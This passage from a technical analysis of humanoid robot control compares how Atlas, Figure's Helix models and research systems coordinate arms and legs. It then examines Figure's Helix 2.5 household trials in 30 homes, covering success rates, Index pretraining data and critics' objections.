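Operators provided the demonstrations by controlling Atlas through the same MPC with a virtual-reality headset. At first they could control the robot only while it stood still. The engineers then added trackers to the operators' feet, so Atlas could step when the operator stepped. They also added the new commands to the outputs of their existing policy design. Figure made a similar change when it extended S1 from the upper body to the legs.

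In the main demonstration, Atlas sorts parts of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. It steps between a cart, shelves and a bin, and squats with its feet wide apart to reach low objects. Each of the task's three stages starts with a new instruction. The robot can recover when a part falls or the bin's lid closes, because the engineers added demonstrations of such recoveries to the training data.

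Hispanic PR Wire's copy of the announcement, *AI-Powered Robot by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute*, says the policy has "direct control of the entire robot". The policy does choose the movements, but the MPC still computes how to carry them out without falling. Figure's phrase "single neural system" simplifies Helix 02 similarly, although Helix 02's balance layer is also a neural network.

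S0 and the MPC both receive commands for the arms and legs together, so both can adjust the legs as the arms move. Atlas's policy specifies where a hand should go, and the MPC finds suitable joint angles. S1, however, has to choose every joint angle itself, so it has more to learn.

The MPC can apply a new torque limit as soon as an engineer enters it, whereas S0 might need retraining. But the MPC needs a reasonably accurate model of loads and contacts, as the older whole-body controllers did, while S0 must be trained on loads and contacts like those it will encounter.

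The Atlas demonstration shows that one learned policy can coordinate hands and feet on top of a conventional balance controller, but not which kind of balance controller works better. Boston Dynamics reports no success rate and no comparison with separately controlled legs.

### Where the benefit comes from

The table applies the three meanings of unified control to the main systems.

| System | What moves the arms and legs | Trained together? | What the leg controller receives about the arms |
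|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Two networks | Yes | Arm posture and previous arm commands |
| ULC | One network | Yes | Arm posture and current arm targets |
| WholeBodyVLA | One VLA and a separate leg policy | No | No arm targets; the VLA coordinates the two |
| OpenHLM, every joint | One VLA and one whole-body tracker | No | Arm posture and upcoming arm targets |
| Atlas | One policy and an MPC | No, the MPC is not learned | Hand and torso targets |
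| Helix 02 | S1 and S0 | S0 trained separately in simulation | Arm posture and at least the current arm targets |

FALCON's two networks outperformed a single policy, but ULC's single policy outperformed FALCON. R²S² also uses a single policy, and its arms are less accurate than FALCON's. The number of networks therefore does not explain the results. Each group put the most work into its own design, and details such as ULC's arm correction changed the errors as much as the choice between one network and two.

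It is also unclear how much training the networks together helps, because none of these studies trained the same arm and leg networks both together and separately. FALCON walked about as accurately as a leg policy trained without a learned arm policy, as long as both had practised with forces on the hands. WholeBodyVLA and OpenHLM worked well with lower-level controllers that had been trained separately. Training S0 without the household tasks therefore doesn't necessarily put Helix 02 at a disadvantage.

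The experiments give the most support to passing information between arm and leg control, especially when the robot decides how to move. WholeBodyVLA and the person-steered pipeline used the same robot, leg policy and arm model, and differed mainly in whether the choice of where to stand took the coming grasp into account. In OpenHLM, the robot did much better with the same tracker when the VLA could specify the movements of the legs as well as the hands. The WholeBodyVLA comparison rests mostly on one task with 25 attempts, and the OpenHLM comparison on five attempts per interface, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

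There is less evidence about the faster exchange, in which the legs respond to an arm movement within a fraction of a second. The mechanics in the first section suggest that it should matter for quick reaches and heavy loads, but none of these studies compares otherwise identical leg controllers with and without arm readings.

None of these results transfers directly to the Figure 03, because the G1 weighs about 60 percent as much and most of the tasks involved light objects. Figure could test the fast exchange on its own robot by sending S0 the arm targets 0.2 seconds late and the leg targets on time. The arms' motors would have to receive their targets directly, so that the arms still move on time. If advance information matters, the delay should make the robot sway more during fast reaches with a heavy object but make little difference during slow ones.

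## Helix 2.5: measured success in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published a count of attempts, which its Helix 02 household videos had lacked. Adcock (2026) announced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, on 17 September, writing that Figure had "rented 30 homes in the Bay Area" and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The robot finished the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts (56 percent). An otherwise identical model without the new pretraining finished it 35 times. The counts come from Figure's technical post, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, whose charts PyTorchKR copied ten days later.

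### Three tasks and how Figure scored them

All three tasks combine walking with handling objects. In the living room, the Figure 03 robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket. In the laundry task, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make the bed, it had to bring two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top of the bed and spread the duvet flat.

Figure ran 140 trials of each task with each model. If it spread them evenly across the homes, each model had 14 trials per home, or four or five per task. The robot used the sofas, beds and worktops already in the homes, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. An AI model compared these items with the task training data, and a person reviewed the result, to make sure none had appeared there.

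To make the starting positions untidy, staff scattered toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put down towels without controlling their direction or creases, and messed up the bedding. They followed the same procedure for both models but did not recreate the exact arrangement for each trial.

Figure gave no partial credit in the main results. A towel that the robot folded but failed to put in the basket counted as a failure, and one failed towel out of four meant a failed trial. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

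Those limits leave time for second attempts. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives times of about a minute and a half for one living-room run in Figure's video and more than five minutes for folding four towels. The limits add up to about 14 minutes for the living-room task and about 12 minutes for the towels.

| Task | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
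|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9 percent, but 35 of 420 is 8.3 percent. Among news reports, Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, gives 8 percent, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives 9 percent. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. The gap between the two models is about 48 percentage points, some 17 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

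The success rates for single tasks are less precise, with a standard error of about four percentage points over 140 trials each, so the higher rate for beds than for towels may be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because trials in the same home share the same furniture and light.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), from a Chinese technology magazine, describes the evaluation as blind. That normally means that the judges did not know which model was running, which is useful when they have to decide whether a duvet is flat. The article also quotes Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, as saying that the robot succeeded in every one of the 30 homes. This is a weaker result than it sounds. Even in a home where the robot succeeded only 20 percent of the time, 14 independent trials would include at least one success with a probability of

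1 − 0.8¹⁴ = 0.96.

Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes, far more than January's four-minute kitchen run, but it still doesn't show every run. If the durations in 智东西's report are typical, the 56 successful toy runs and 87 successful towel runs alone would last more than eight hours.

### From whole tasks to single objects

The robot did worst with the toys, but that task also gave it the most chances to fail. If the errors are independent and there are 14 toys, the success rate per toy is

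0.40^(1/14) = 0.94.

The same calculation works for the other two tasks, one with four towels and the other with four parts (two pillows and two sides of the duvet).

| Task | Items per trial | Implied success per item without Index | Implied success per item with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Tidying toys | about 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 58% | 91% |

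Toys therefore have the lowest success rate per task and the highest per item. The baseline also looks better per item, since a robot that completes only one living room in 20 may still put away four toys out of five. Pretraining on Index reduced failures per item by a factor of three to four. Because a task counts as complete only if every item succeeds, this led to a much larger improvement in completed tasks.

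To tidy 90 percent of living rooms, the robot would need to succeed with 99.25 percent of toys, failing with about one in 133. It now fails with about one in 16.

The assumption of independent errors matters because robots that complete 40 percent of their runs can put away very different shares of the toys. If every failed run missed exactly one toy, the robot put away 96 percent of them. If the failed runs missed half the toys on average, because a dark rug hid them or the robot got stuck behind a table, it put away only 70 percent. An owner would find the robot useful in the first case and annoying in the second. Figure could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the number of toys left over in each trial.

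### What was new to the robot

Figure calls these results zero-shot, meaning that the robot worked in places and on objects absent from its training. It had, however, been trained on the chores. Figure pretrained one base model on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) separately for each chore, using data from other places. This produced three sets of weights.

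Each set stayed the same in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use results from those homes to choose which version to run. These are good precautions, since a team that tries several versions and reports the best one can easily overstate its success rate.

As PyTorchKR points out, the three chores share a base model, but no single model does all three. To tidy the toys and then make the bed, a robot would have to load different weights in between, and a person or program would have to decide when. A fourth chore would need its own training data and fine-tuning, but if the results hold up, Figure would not need to collect that data in every customer's home.

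### Index

Index is a much larger successor to Project Go-Big, Figure's 2025 collection of video from people's daily lives. People film themselves doing chores or paid work and upload the videos through an app. Figure's *Introducing Index* lists tasks such as laundry, cooking, changing oil and clearing restaurant tables.

By the public launch on 25 August 2026, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times, and more than 44,000 of them contributed each week. Contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million. They were adding 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index takes in 500 hours of video, equal to all of the original Helix's teleoperation data, in about 17 minutes. Fox reported in October that the rate had risen to 35 minutes per second and the number of weekly contributors to more than 90,000.

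Before this becomes training data, software removes poor-quality videos and people check samples for deliberate cheating. The system then discards clips that are too similar to ones already accepted, adjusts the mix of tasks, and adds written descriptions. For every 1,000 hours, Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or less than nine hours per environment.

*Introducing Index* does not explain how Figure uses the videos to teach a robot. Figure may adapt the people's movements to the robot, as it did with the recordings for S0, or it may train the network to predict the video itself.

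None of the three test chores makes up more than 1.90 percent of the pretraining data, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a summary of Figure's post by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Figure presents this as evidence that the model did not simply practice them. But a small share of a very large dataset can still be a lot of practice. At August's rate, one day of uploads is 43,200 hours, and 1.90 percent of that is about 820 hours, more than the original Helix's entire training data.

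### What the comparison isolates

The trials compared two models with the same architecture, training settings and task data. One began task training from random weights. The other, Helix 2.5, began from weights that had been pretrained from scratch using only Index. The difference in results therefore comes from the pretraining, which makes this the best-controlled experiment Figure has published about Helix.

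The comparison also matters for whole-body control, because both models used the same architecture to move the whole robot, yet one completed only 8 percent of its tasks. A network that can coordinate a reach with a step still has to learn when to do so, and training on the task data alone did not prepare it well enough for an unfamiliar room.

Random weights are a low starting point, however. Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model that already had some ability to recognise towels and beds, as a household robot project in 2026 normally would. The experiment shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than starting from an ordinary vision-language model. A third model that started like Helix 02, trained on the same task data and tested in the same 30 homes, would provide that comparison.

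### How often Helix 02 succeeded

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same task on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 achieved a comparable success rate with half as much task data, in 30 homes where Figure had collected none. 腾讯科技 quotes Figure's summary of this as a twofold reduction in the cost of specifying a behaviour and a thirtyfold increase in the number of places where the robot can perform it.

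腾讯科技's summary describes Helix 02's success rate only as "comparable," and 爱范儿 writes that Helix 2.5 matched the older model's rate at a single site, without giving a number. If "comparable" means about equal and Figure scored both models by the same rules, Helix 2.5's results imply that Helix 02 completed roughly 40 to 67 percent of its runs, depending on the chore, in a place it had been trained for.

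A robot that completes 40 percent of its runs needs two or three attempts on average to produce a flawless video. The Helix 02 living room video of March 2026 could therefore have been recorded without unusual luck, even if the robot failed more often than it succeeded. The estimate does not extend to the kitchen run, which was a different and longer task.

Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Helix 02, but that comparison leaves out Index, so Helix 2.5 used far more data in total. The two models also started from different weights, and Figure tested them in different places, so the halving may not be due to Index alone. For a company that wants to serve many homes, the reduction in task data could still be much larger than half. If Helix 02 needs one batch of data for each home, 30 homes take 30 batches, while Helix 2.5 needs half a batch for all of them, which is 60 times less. This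 overstates the reduction if data from one home would have helped Helix 02 in the next.

Helix 02 also depended on local data for its industrial work. 腾讯科技 mentions a 200-hour run of autonomous logistics work, for which the training data again came from the place where the robot would operate. This is reasonable in a warehouse, where the conveyor stays in place, but 极客公园 observes that a home robot that needs new data and training at every address is hard to sell as a finished product.

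### Did the legs, the hands or the cameras fail?

Helix 2.5 failed in 183 trials. 腾讯科技's summary and 智东西's report do not break these down into failures that began with a fall or a bad standing position, a missed grasp, or a toy the robot did not notice. That breakdown would help show how well Helix 2.5 combines walking with handling objects. Both also omit the number of times a person stepped in for safety, which would at least set an upper limit on the number of falls that needed help.

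According to 智东西, the robot recovered from errors such as failing to pick up an object or take hold of the duvet by stepping back, repositioning itself and trying again. 腾讯科技 adds that the robot sometimes changed its stance or walked around to the other side of the bed. In one living-room run, it missed the last toy, then succeeded from a different angle.

These recoveries are the trials' most direct evidence that controlling the arms and legs together helps, because one learned policy moved the feet in response to the hand missing. They also show that the robot did not always stand in a good position at first.

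The success rates per item suggest, but only weakly, that walking was not the main problem. Folding towels probably requires the least walking of the three chores, but had the highest implied failure rate per item, 11 percent, compared with 6 percent for toys. Cloth is also harder to handle than a toy, and a fold takes several grasps, so the comparison reveals little about how well the robot walks. Figure could settle the question by tracing each of its 183 failures to the first error, as Wang and colleagues did with their two-armed mobile robot.

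### Objections to the claim of generalisation

Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics responded to the results by saying that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability, according to 极客公园. A robot that fails in nearly half its attempts is hard to leave alone with breakable objects, children or pets. Salvador similarly sees a "substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work".

Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 system succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1 percent. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62 percent, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment while each of Figure's involved four towels. The number of items explains only a small part of the gap, because a robot that succeeds with 99.1 percent of garments would fold four in a row 96 percent of the time. Differences in the test sites, the cloth and the required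 movements may explain more.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots, went further. He welcomed the publication of success rates but argued that these rates prove that imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy recorded behaviour, does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

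That definition combines reliability and generalisation, which engineers can measure separately. A robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time in new homes and 58 percent in familiar ones generalises almost perfectly but is unreliable everywhere. If it succeeded 95 percent of the time in familiar homes, the same 56 percent would be evidence of poor generalisation. Running Helix 2.5 in the places where Figure collected its task data would show which interpretation is right. The closest evidence is the comparison with Helix 02, which had a similar success rate at a familiar site. That favours the first interpretation, so Zhao's objection is the stronger of the two.

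The homes may also have been easier than most. 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes, though the article calls the result a considerable advance. All 30 were rentals in one region. A rented home may have fewer belongings than one where a family has lived for ten years, and clearer floors, which make walking in particular easier.

The robot's speed and cost also remain open questions. Epoch AI considers both in its review of autonomous robots, along with success rates, types of failure and how well robots work in new places. Five minutes for four towels is several times as long as a person needs, and Figure's trials did not compare the robot with people.

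According to 腾讯科技, Figure writes that Helix 2.5 does not solve the problem of a general-purpose humanoid and is only initial evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from people to robots in new places. Figure plans to improve it with more data and computing power. Fox reports an initial commitment of $3.5 billion and access to as many as 100,000 Nvidia processors, with the first due in the second half of 2027.

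Figure justifies that investment with what it calls a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's error. It pretrained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index data, each double the last, then fine-tuned all four on the same task data. It measured how well each model predicted the robot's next actions in recordings kept out of training. The error fell smoothly with every doubling. Figure used the results from the three models trained on less data to predict the error of the fourth, and missed by only 0.54 percent of the total change in error across the range.

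This is a real forecast, since a curve fitted to three points could easily have missed the fourth. But it predicts the model's error in predicting actions, and no established formula converts that error into a rate of completed chores. A slightly better prediction may not affect a grasp that already works, or it may save one that would have failed by a millimetre. Pretraining on Index has so far cut the implied failure rate per toy about threefold, from 19 to 6 percent. Figure would have to cut it more than eightfold further to tidy nine living rooms out of ten.
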